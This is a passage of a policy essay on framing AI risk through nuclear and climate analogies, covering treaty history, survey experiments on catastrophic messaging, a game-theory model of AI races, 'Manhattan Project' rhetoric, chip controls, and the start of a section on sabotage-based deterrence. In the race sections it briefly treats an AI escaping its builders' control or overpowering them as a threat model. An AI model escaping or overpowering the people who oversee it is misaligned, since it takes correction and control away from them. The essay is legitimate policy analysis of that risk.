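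The Montreal Protocol is the great success among environmental treaties. It phased out CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere and let in more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett cites American government estimates that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion. The United States had little reason to free-ride, because it would have gained about $1.4 trillion, some 65 times the cost, even if no other country had acted.

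The negotiators also gave countries economic reasons to join. Parties could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and from 1990 a fund paid for developing countries to switch to substitutes. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. The parties can also speed up cuts in chemicals the treaty already covers without every country having to ratify the change, and an AI treaty would need similar flexibility.

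Montreal also counts against Cooper's claim that governments wait for a disaster, because they accepted costly binding rules before scientists could point to many victims. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but had not yet proved its cause when countries signed the treaty two years later. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the hole played no part in the formal talks. It did alarm the public, which probably made agreement easier.

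The Kyoto Protocol had the same legal force and much worse incentives. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy and had no cheap substitute, so the treaty came much closer to the example in which a state pays 10 and receives 1. It limited the emissions of industrialised countries only. In July 1997, before the negotiations had finished, the American Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The United States signed but never ratified. Canada withdrew in 2011, when it was about to miss its target. The countries that stayed in all met their limits, some by buying credits from others, but much of the fall in emissions came from the collapse of Soviet industry. China, which had no limit, became the largest emitter in about 2006.

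A country that missed its Kyoto target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 per cent. It could avoid the penalty by not accepting a target for that period. States will agree to penalties more readily if they can leave before the penalties apply, but such binding rules do little to stop free-riding.

The Paris Agreement took the opposite approach and let every country choose its own target. It is a treaty that requires countries to submit a new target every five years, but not to meet it. On the last day of the talks, the United States objected to a draft that said developed countries "shall" set economy-wide targets. The Americans needed "should", because a binding duty might have required a vote in the Senate. When governments adopted the agreement, the UN expected 3 to 3.5°C of warming this century. It now expects about 2.8°C under existing policies. Cheaper solar power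 and batteries would have achieved some of that reduction anyway, although national targets helped create the market that made them cheap.

Despite these lighter duties, the United States withdrew from the Paris Agreement for a second time on 27 January 2026, a year after giving notice (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2025). A month later it gave notice that it would also leave the UNFCCC, on 27 February 2027 (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2026). It is the only country ever to have announced that it would leave the UNFCCC (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*). The Trump administration also intends to leave the IPCC and dozens of other international bodies involved in climate policy (Resources).

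The UNFCCC is a binding treaty that the US Senate approved in 1992. The United States can leave it by giving a year's written notice, and an AI treaty with a similar exit clause would be no harder to leave.

### Did the language of security help?

Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver use the term "macrosecuritisation" for attempts to present something as a threat to all of humanity rather than just to one nation. Scholars disagree about whether attempts to present climate change this way did any good.

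Maria Julia Trombetta made a case for discussing climate change in security terms in *Environmental Security and Climate Change* (2008). Critics had expected talk of security to bring in secrecy, enemies and soldiers. In Trombetta's account, the climate debate instead began to change what governments meant by security, with more attention to prevention and to actors other than states. NUPI's *Russia’s ‘nyet’ does not mean climate security is off the Security Council* offers some practical evidence for this view. It points out that most UN peace operations are in the countries that climate change affects most, so the Council has to deal with climate change whether or not Russia accepts it as a security issue.

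In *Politics for the Day after Tomorrow* (2012), Chris Methmann and Delf Rothe asked why politicians who describe climate change as an apocalypse respond to it with ordinary measures. They argued that a catastrophe too large to picture encourages governments to manage risks through routine, technical steps. Leaders in office who speak of human extinction from AI and then call for a panel or a framework fit this pattern quite well.

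Others think the language of security does harm. Daniel Deudney warned in 1990 that national security was a poor model for environmental problems. Armies prepare for an enemy who intends harm, whereas pollution is usually a side effect of ordinary business, and appeals to national security encourage people to see foreigners as rivals when they need to cooperate. Betsy Hartmann argued in 2010 that stories about climate wars and climate refugees portray poor people as a danger to rich countries, which can become an excuse for tighter borders and a larger military role in aid.

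The order of events supports the sceptics, at least on binding rules. Governments agreed the Montreal and Kyoto treaties before Beckett's debate. The Paris Agreement came after it, but the text refers to food security and not to international peace and security. The joint announcement of climate targets by American and Chinese leaders in November 2014 was probably more important to the agreement's success than anything the Security Council did. The Toronto conference of 1988 is the best counterexample, since governments began negotiating the UNFCCC within three years. But that summer the United States also had a severe drought, and a NASA scientist's testimony that warming had begun was widely reported, so it is hard to say how much the comparison with nuclear war contributed.

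The one clear effect of the security label was to start an argument about which countries should decide. Russia, India and China resisted moving climate change to the Security Council. The United States is the main opponent of international control of AI, and it also has a veto on the Council. Calling AI a security threat could also worry the developing countries whose votes created the UN panel, because they want access to AI and the United States cites security when it restricts exports of advanced chips.

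Deudney's objection is weaker for AI than for climate. Some people intend to use AI to attack others, and armed forces want it for its military value, so security officials can't leave the subject to environment or technology ministries. The climate record therefore can't show that a security argument about AI is bound to fail, but it does suggest that such an argument won't replace the incentives that made the Montreal Protocol work.

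Frontier AI has some of the features that helped the Montreal Protocol succeed. A few companies dominate, and countries that supply chips could refuse to trade with those that reject the rules. But no company has a safe substitute for frontier AI to sell, as DuPont had for CFCs, and the American government doesn't believe that restraint would benefit it.

Narrower rules come closer to the Montreal Protocol. Checking orders for synthetic DNA, for example, would cost little and would protect the country that required it, even if others did nothing. A buyer turned away by one supplier could still try another abroad, so governments would probably also need to copy the protocol's trade rule and refuse imports from companies that don't check.

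## Does catastrophic framing change what people support?

Researchers can use survey experiments to test how security language affects ordinary citizens, though they can't rerun the Security Council's climate debates without it. They randomly assign people to read different descriptions of the same danger, then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups' answers is probably an effect of the description.

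No published experiment appears to have tested Yvette Cooper's Hiroshima comparison, or any other comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. The closest experiments tested how people respond to warnings that AI could end humanity, articles about an arms race with China, and descriptions of climate change as a security threat.

### Warnings of extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each group read five headlines, with a few opening lines, about one topic: AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its present harms (such as bias and misinformation) or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups.

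The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale, the effect was 0.31 points, and it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

Extinction warnings did not consistently make people care less about present harms, which respondents always considered more likely. In the May 2024 experiment, people who read the warnings rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this did not happen again in June. The results therefore offer little support, at least for individual readers, for Kamala Harris's worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result does not show whether such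 talk changes what institutions fund and regulate.

Hoes and Gilardi's article is mostly about beliefs, and someone can believe that AI is dangerous without wanting any particular policy. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues asked Americans about developing, funding and banning AI. Those who read a text that presented AI as a Pandora's box supported AI less than those who read one about social progress. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference by themselves. This comparison of the two texts doesn't show whether the frightening one lowered support or the hopeful one raised it.

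Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for messages that would make Americans sign a petition or contact a politician. They showed 1,063 people four messages at a time, from a set of 18, and asked which were the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, while messages about existential risk came last.

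Trippenbach and colleagues are advocates who want the public to demand AI regulation, so they have a strong incentive to find messages that work. But their method only ranks messages against each other, so even the lowest-ranked message may persuade people who see it alone, as Hoes and Gilardi's headlines did.

They also suggest why a warning about nuclear war might work when one about AI doesn't. By 1983, when the television film *The Day After* showed Americans a nuclear attack, schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions of adults remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. AI has no such images. Comparing it with Hiroshima might strengthen a warning by evoking those images, or weaken it by reminding people that AI has never destroyed a city.

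### A race or a shared danger

The best experiment on rivalry with China is several years old. It is in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a report that the research centre published in January 2019. All the respondents, who were American, read that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

- the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, with a quotation from a National Security Council official;
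- the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk;
- the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then gave their views on two policies. One was to invest more in military AI even if this made the race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages.

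Only the Musk article had a clear effect. GovAI reports that reading it reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, but it did not clearly increase support for cooperation. The Hawking article described the same danger and had no clear effect, so Musk's name or the exact wording may have mattered more than the danger did. Testing three articles on two policies gave six comparisons, and one effect could have appeared by chance. The article in favour of investing may have had little effect because everyone, including the control group, had already read about the race.

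Respondents' views on building more military AI were almost unrelated to their views on cooperating with China to avoid an arms race (the correlation was −0.05). Many saw no contradiction between the two.

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found a larger change when it reminded people about China. After respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, the share who wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33 per cent. The same people answered twice and there was no control group, so this was not an experiment.

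*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a very small experiment in which 42 people from an online discussion group estimated the chances of various agreements between the United States and China over the next hundred years. About half of them first imagined being an American president whose advisers reported a Chinese AI breakthrough and unanimously recommended a military strike. This group put the chance that the two countries would inspect each other's AI laboratories at 28 per cent, compared with 23 per cent in the control group, and the chance of a robust joint pause at 19 per cent, compared with 13 per cent.

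These were predictions rather than preferences, and the sample is far too small to settle anything. But 38 per cent of those who read the scenario, only about eight people, authorised the strike. A crisis that makes cooperation seem more likely can also make an attack seem reasonable, as fear of a Soviet bomb did for some Americans in the 1940s.

### An experiment on legislators

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports an experiment on American state legislators. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a non-partisan think tank to email all of them, about 7,300 people. Some received a story about AI, such as one about growing competition with China or one about a man wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition error. Others received expert information, and a control group received only basic facts about the think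 tank.

Legislators who received a story were 30 per cent more likely than the control group to click on a link or register for a webinar. Expert information had about the same effect. Stories about social and ethical harm attracted as much interest as those about the economy and China, among both Republicans and Democrats.

This is useful evidence because the legislators didn't know they were in an experiment, so they had no reason to give a respectable answer. But a click shows curiosity rather than support for a policy. State legislators also don't negotiate or ratify treaties, and the emails went out a year before ChatGPT made AI a subject of everyday politics.

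### Support for a pause and for international rules

In April 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked Americans whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, randomly assigning them different versions of the question. Support was 58 per cent with no explanation, 61 per cent after an argument for the pause, and 60 per cent after arguments on both sides. The argument for the pause made little difference because most people already supported it.

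Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, provide the best evidence on support for international rules. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals that differed at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. The survey did not vary how it described the danger.

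Putting safety first made a proposal about 12 percentage points more likely to win than putting innovation first. International rules had an advantage of only about 3 points over national ones, though the advantage was larger for AI in warfare. For comparison, people chose whichever proposal appeared first 56 per cent of the time, an advantage of nearly 12 points. Random ordering keeps this from distorting the results, but the size of the effect suggests many respondents didn't feel strongly about the level at which AI is regulated.

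The preference for international rules was also missing in China and the United States, where it would matter most. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Respondents in the other five countries favoured international rules.

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people who see AI as a risk with those who see it as an opportunity. The worried group cared much more about safety, but the two groups differed less on whether rules should be national or international. The stronger preference for international AI rules was instead found among people who generally favour international cooperation. This is a correlation, but it suggests that frightening people about AI would mostly increase demand for safety rules of some kind, which a government could satisfy with national rules.

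Fear may increase support for military AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, found that those who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military uses, the opposite of what the researchers expected. One possible reason is that people who think AI is dangerous don't want their country to be without it.

Polls that ask Americans to choose between safety and leadership in AI mostly find support for safety. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 per cent to 8, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 per cent to 21. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports an April 2026 poll in which most voters chose stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead.

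But Americans also value leadership in AI when they don't have to choose between it and other goals. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 per cent rated the importance of leading the world in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and 37 per cent gave it a 10. Officials can cite this poll to claim public support for a race, or the other polls to claim support for rules.

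Public support for a treaty also depends on trust in the other side. America's New Majority Project found that 74 per cent of Americans, including 66 per cent of Democrats, didn't trust China's Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI. Some people who tell pollsters they want cooperation would probably oppose a particular treaty if they thought China would break it, so verification matters for winning over voters as well as governments.

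### Climate change as a security threat

Researchers have tested security language on climate change for longer than on AI, and the results give little reason to expect it to win over everybody. Lindahl, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *How framing and crisis saliency can reshape political coalitions*, asked people in six European countries to rate three EU policies: more renewable energy, greater efficiency and a minimum energy tax. One introduction said that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had caused energy shortages and made it important to secure supplies. The other said that floods and droughts had caused food shortages and made it important to avoid further climate change.

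Average support was 4.79 out of 7 after the security introduction and 4.76 after the climate one. With more than 11,000 people in the analysis, any real difference in average support is probably smaller than a tenth of a point. No group read a neutral introduction, so both texts could have raised support by the same amount.

Opposite effects in different groups cancelled out in the averages. Compared with the security introduction, the climate introduction increased support among people who considered climate change the most important crisis of the past decade, and reduced it among those more concerned about immigration or the economy. Lindahl and colleagues conclude that framing changes who supports a policy more than how many people support it.

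*How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy* (Singh and Swanson, 2017) is the classic warning about backlash. Americans read one of three texts about climate change. One said that it would worsen conflict, hunger and instability and affect how the armed forces carry out their missions, and the others were about human rights and environmental science. Overall, none of the texts led people to rate climate policy as more important than the control group did. When the texts named an official source, such as the Defense Department, Republicans rated climate policy about 1.5 to 2 points lower out of 10 than those in the control group.

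Each group had only about 150 people, and far fewer Republicans, so the size of that backlash is very uncertain. Republicans may not even reliably react this way. Gainous and Merry (2022), in *Climate Change as a National Security Issue*, tested three kinds of security argument and found the opposite pattern, with concern or support rising among Republicans and falling among Democrats. The argument about dependence on foreign energy had the strongest effect. Myers and colleagues had found in 2010 that a security message could anger people who already doubted climate change.

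The speaker matters as well. *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications* (Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland, 2019) tested the same climate appeals attributed to climate scientists, military officials or leaders of either American party. Naming military or Republican leaders could make an appeal more effective. If the same is true of warnings about AI, an American general might persuade people whom a British Labour minister could not.

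Most of these experiments also don't show participants opposing messages. *Public Engagement with Climate Change and Health* reviews research in which a message about health lost much of its effect, especially on conservatives, when people also read a denial of climate change. Someone who hears Cooper's warning may also hear Donald Trump call such fears a hoax, but no AI experiment in this section tested the effect of hearing both.

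The studies with the clearest designs compare as follows. The interval for Lindahl and colleagues comes from their published test statistic:

| Experiment | Where and when | People | Texts compared | Outcome and effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | United States, February 2024 | 3,000 | Extinction headlines or none | AI's perceived ability to cause catastrophe, 1 to 5: up 0.28 (adjusted *p* below 0.01) |
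| Hoes and Gilardi | United States, June 2024 | 4,800 | Extinction headlines or none | Same question: up 0.25 (adjusted *p* = 0.01) |
| GovAI | United States, June 2018 | 2,000 | Article on war risk or none | Agreement with military AI investment: down 27%; no clear change on cooperation |
| Schiff and Schiff | American state legislators, late 2021 | About 7,300 | Story or basic facts | Clicks and webinar sign-ups: up 30% |
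| Lindahl and colleagues | Six European countries, published 2026 | 11,348 | Energy security or climate | Policy support, 1 to 7: 0.03 higher for security (95% interval −0.03 to 0.08) |
| Singh and Swanson | United States, March 2015 | 1,053 | Security text or none | Importance of climate policy, 0 to 10: no clear increase overall |

### How people rank the three dangers

For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, more than a thousand experts and leaders from business, government, universities and elsewhere rated how severe each risk would be over two years and over ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI" ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the biggest rise of any risk. Extreme weather ranked first over ten years, according to Eco-Business' *Geoeconomic conflict overshadows climate in WEF risk report*.

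In a separate question, respondents chose the one risk they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. AI came eighth, and biological, chemical or nuclear weapons came 22nd. Experts worried about nuclear war could have chosen armed conflict between states, which came second and would include most routes to a nuclear exchange. The order also partly reflects the question, since a terrible disaster can still be unlikely in a given year.

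The Munich Security Index is based on surveys of the public in the G7 countries, Brazil, India, China and South Africa. Respondents rate 32 dangers by how great a risk each poses to their own country, how severe and imminent it is, whether it is growing and how well prepared the country is, and the index combines these answers. In Kekst CNC's *2025 Munich Security Index* (2025), the three environmental risks ranked highest overall. Respondents in China were unusual in ranking the use of nuclear weapons by an aggressor among their greatest worries.

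A year later, people in the G7 were more concerned about cyberattacks, economic crises and disinformation. The share who saw climate change and extreme weather as imminent had fallen to its lowest level since the index began in 2021, according to Kekst CNC's *Munich Security Index 2026 Key Findings for Businesses* (2026). Respondents in the four other countries still ranked environmental risks highest. Brandsit's *New threat hierarchy* reports that autonomous robots and AI have risen twelve places in the index in five years. GZERO Media (2026) noted that in nearly all the G7 countries, the perceived risk from the United States grew more than any other in the latest edition.

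GovAI's *Appendix C* reports a 2018 American survey that allows a more direct comparison. Weapons of mass destruction had the highest expected impact of 15 global risks, at 3.04 on a scale from 0 to 4. AI scored 2.29 and failure to address climate change 2.25. Respondents also thought AI was less likely to cause harm than either of the others. The gap in expected impact suggests that comparing AI with nuclear weapons would not have seemed natural to most people in 2018.

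Pollsters have also asked people whether they agree with the 2023 statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70 per cent of American voters agreed with it, and a 2024 survey in which only about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates did. To learn how much the words "nuclear war" affect agreement, researchers would have to remove them for a random half of the respondents.

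A similar experiment could test the Hiroshima comparison. If 60 per cent of people supported an AI treaty after a plain warning, and 65 per cent after the same warning with the comparison added, researchers would need about 1,470 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Adding one version about extinction and another about nuclear war would bring the total to about 5,900 people, fewer than half the number Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed.

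### From a survey answer to a negotiating mandate

Survey experiments usually measure opinions within minutes of the reading, so they don't show whether the effects last. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby found in 2018 that newspaper opinion articles still influenced readers, including policy professionals, a month later. Treaty negotiations can take much longer than that, and the talks that led to the 1963 test ban lasted five years. Politicians can repeat a comparison many times, which might strengthen its effect or make people tired of it.

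Respondents also give up nothing by supporting a rule. Even when a question mentions the cost, as GovAI's and Change Research's did, nobody loses a job or a contract by answering it. Most people don't treat AI as a priority either, and politicians can safely ignore a large majority on a subject that decides few votes. In a survey of five Western countries, Trippenbach and colleagues report that the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

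The United States is the clearest example. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, which favours innovation and leaves much to companies, fits public preferences worst of the approaches they compare, even among Americans. American diplomats can't negotiate binding limits unless the president wants them to, and a formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Voters can put pressure on the president and the Senate, but many already favour safety rules, so few people are left for a more frightening comparison to persuade. The comparison might have more effect by making existing supporters care enough to vote on the issue, but these experiments did not measure that.

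## Can the nuclear comparison speed up a race?

A leader who believes AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons may try to limit it, or may try to get the most powerful version before anyone else does. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, drew both conclusions about the bomb. In 1939 he helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build one, which helped to start the American programme. In July 1945, with Germany beaten, Szilard organised a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused published terms of surrender. He thought the weapon terribly destructive both times, but his main fear had changed from Hitler having it to several rival powers having it.

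### Threats to the nation and threats to humanity

In securitisation theory, a speaker always names something whose survival is at stake. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, observed that the theory had mainly covered the middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups treat each other as friends or enemies. They added the concept of macrosecuritisation to cover securitisation above that level. The Cold War is an example, because each side said it was defending a whole way of life, and many local conflicts became part of the larger one. Later writers mostly use the term for claims that humanity itself is in danger.

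Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, used the idea to study why states so rarely take drastic action against dangers to everyone. *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial post, reproduces the abstract of the doctoral dissertation he had just finished when he died. Sears blames rivalry between the great powers. He argues that no world government can act for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the most powerful states agree that they all face the same threat. Within each state, people who say humanity is in danger compete with people who say the nation is. The appeal to humanity fails when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

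Sears thought the result depended on how stable the balance of power was, how influential interested groups at home were, and what leaders believed about the threat. The failure of the Baruch Plan in 1946 fits this explanation well, because the American nuclear monopoly could end at any time, General Groves controlled information, and Truman and Stalin distrusted each other.

That episode was one of his three detailed cases, along with the 1972 convention on biological weapons and AI since 2014. He also looked at others, and *Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023), a tribute by a Cambridge researcher who knew him, lists some of the results. The great powers came to treat biological weapons, nuclear winter and the spread of nuclear weapons as threats to everyone. They did not do so in the cases of international control of atomic energy, a ban on nuclear weapons, climate change, biodiversity loss or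 AI.

Belfield doubts that the biological weapons convention was a success, because the Soviet Union cheated, but he would add the limits on missile defence to the list of successes. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, are stricter and find that no attempt has yet succeeded for nuclear weapons or climate change. There are so few cases that reclassifying one or two of them changes the pattern a good deal.

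A simpler explanation for the successes is that the great powers gave up little. The NPT set no date by which the nuclear powers had to disarm, and President Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969. Governments may have agreed because they had little to lose, whatever they said about humanity. AI would be a hard case under either explanation, since both leading powers find it valuable and each fears the other.

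An appeal to humanity's survival can also do harm when it works. Belfield notes that security language can be used to justify illegitimate or counterproductive policies. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether a policy made in humanity's name would safeguard people or globalise power.

### A game between two states

A simple game shows how the same two governments could reach opposite decisions. Each chooses to race for more powerful AI or to hold back. The numbers are hypothetical, and higher is better.

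| What leaders believe | Both hold back | One races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rivalry | 3 each | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 2 each |
| Shared danger | 3 each | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other | 1 each |
| Winner takes all | 3 each | 6 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 each |

An ordinary rivalry is what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival holds back, a state scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the state scores 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better either way, so both states race and score 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would have scored if both had held back.

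If leaders believe that racing endangers the racer too, a state whose rival holds back gets 3 by holding back and only 2 by racing. Mutual restraint is now stable, but only if each state trusts the other to hold back, because a state that expects its rival to race still does better by racing (1 instead of 0). With these numbers, a government does better on average by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same.

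If leaders believe the winner takes everything, a state gains 3 points by racing when its rival holds back and 2 points when its rival races, compared with 1 point in either case in an ordinary rivalry. Promises also become harder to enforce. Suppose two states face the same choice every year, and each threatens to race forever if the other breaks the deal. In an ordinary rivalry, the threat works if each state values next year at least half as much as this year. When the winner takes all, each must value next year at least three-quarters as much, and if one side wins outright, the other may never get a chance to punish it.

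A warning or slogan can change leaders' decision by changing which of these games they think they are playing. Saying that AI could escape everyone's control describes a shared danger, while saying that whoever gets it first will rule describes a contest with one winner. Convincing one government that the danger is shared is not enough to prevent a race, because if Washington sees a shared danger and Beijing sees a prize, Beijing will race, and Washington, expecting this, will race too.

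The choice to race also depends on how leaders compare losing control of AI with losing to a rival. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to a state, and racing alone is worth 6 unless the state loses control of its AI. If its leaders rate loss of control at 0, the same as defeat, they will prefer mutual restraint only when the chance of losing control is above 50 per cent. If they rate it at −20, they will prefer restraint once the chance is above about 12 per cent.

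In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that officials will reason like those who said "Better dead than Red" in the Cold War, and "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control". They contrast this with the first atomic test, which some scientists had worried might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of that at three in a million.

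In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman call the belief in a single winner self-defeating. A technology that could overpower a nuclear-armed rival could also overpower the state that built it, and a rival that understood the stakes would have reason to attack before the work was finished. Katzke and Futerman allow exceptions if the rival doesn't know what superintelligence could do, the project stays secret, or the rival expects to win, though in the last case victory is far from certain. Their reasoning is good, but it only helps if leaders follow it through, and a president can easily believe that AI will be both strong enough to beat China and obedient enough to control.

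### The American "Manhattan Project"

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, AI that matches the most capable people at most mental tasks. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear weapons have become the dominant comparison for AI and cites this recommendation as one of several examples.

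The energy secretary, Chris Wright, has used the phrase most persistently. In February 2025 he visited Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the original Manhattan Project enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. WPLN's *'We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2'* quotes him as saying it was critical, "just like Manhattan Project 1, that the United States wins this race." The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* reported that he posted in July, "The AI race is the second Manhattan project."

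Donald Trump used the comparison in an executive order on 24 November 2025. The order launches a programme called the Genesis Mission and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Federal Register, 2025). An earlier passage, in an advance copy in the Federal Register, describes America as "in a race for global technology dominance".

The programme is quite different from what the commission wanted. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), it will link supercomputers, AI systems and scientific instruments at 17 national laboratories. It aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The work includes fusion power, new materials and the safety of the nuclear stockpile. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis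 Mission* points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal, "not 26".

Wright also has an institutional reason to like the phrase. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, Poneman (2024) traces the department back through two earlier agencies to the Manhattan Project. He thinks the comparison between AI and atomic fission breaks down quickly, but that the laboratories the project left behind could be useful for AI. An energy secretary who talks about a new Manhattan Project is partly saying that his department should run it. According to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab*, Wright helped launch a session there between government scientists and OpenAI staff. The original project, by contrast, had no private company that was ahead of the government.

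In an essay that the Chinese outlet Caixin carried in October 2026, the historian Adam Tooze objects to the nuclear comparison because it is comforting and gives a sanitised picture of the danger. He says the White House means it to create urgency and drama but also to offer some reassurance. Unlike the bomb, frontier AI came out of private companies and the commercial logic of search engines and advertising.

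The phrase is common, but there is little evidence that it has made anyone build AI faster. Companies were already spending enormous sums for commercial reasons. The phrase more likely helps officials defend what they already want, such as more power stations and lighter regulation. GovAI's experiment with articles about an arms race suggests the phrase may not persuade many voters.

### Chip controls as non-proliferation

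Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips with uranium. They want governments to track advanced chips, stop smuggling and keep the best models secure, so that terrorists and small pariah states can't use AI to make weapons. Hatz describes a related proposal called Chips for Peace, named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and restrict access to chips for countries that don't join.

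The main American controls, introduced in October 2022, restrict sales of advanced chips to China, which is neither a terrorist group nor a small state. The government cited Chinese military uses, including weapons of mass destruction. But a few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said that in technologies such as advanced chips America must keep "as large of a lead as possible". A policy of keeping a lead over one's main rival is closer to CoCom, the committee through which Western countries restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc from 1950, than to the NPT, which the Soviet Union helped to write.

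Someone could support chip controls both to slow a rival and to make a dangerous technology easier to track. The second reason is hard for Beijing to believe as long as the first is official policy. In 2023 China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. The next year it set up a fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, for its own chip industry. It had created similar funds before the American controls, so the controls can't be the only cause, but they gave it a much stronger reason to make its own chips. If it succeeds, other countries will lose one of their few ways to limit Chinese AI.

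Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They see no secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race and little public Chinese talk of getting there first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from it. The American government hasn't acted consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls and allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

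Public behaviour is weak evidence about a secretive government, and some Chinese companies do want superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that it was the company's goal. But the United States has overestimated its rivals in arms races before. German officials had given up on a wartime bomb by 1942, while the Manhattan Project was still growing. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but satellite photographs the next year showed that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles. The United States already had many more by then, and it kept building them.

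Rendall and colleagues worry that China may start to race because it believes the United States is racing. Likewise, in the game above, even a state that sees a shared danger will race if it expects its rival to.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang draw on nuclear history to argue against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's AI chief. They expect that China would see the site from space and would not wait for America to finish. They also reject a voluntary pause, which they think governments would break because nobody could verify it.

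In its place they describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. In the Cold War, mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, each side can ruin the other's attempt to build superintelligence, so neither makes an all-out attempt. A rival that lost control of such a system would endanger everybody, and one that kept control could dominate everybody, so other states would have a reason to stop the project either way. They could go through several steps:

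- spies find out what the rival is building;
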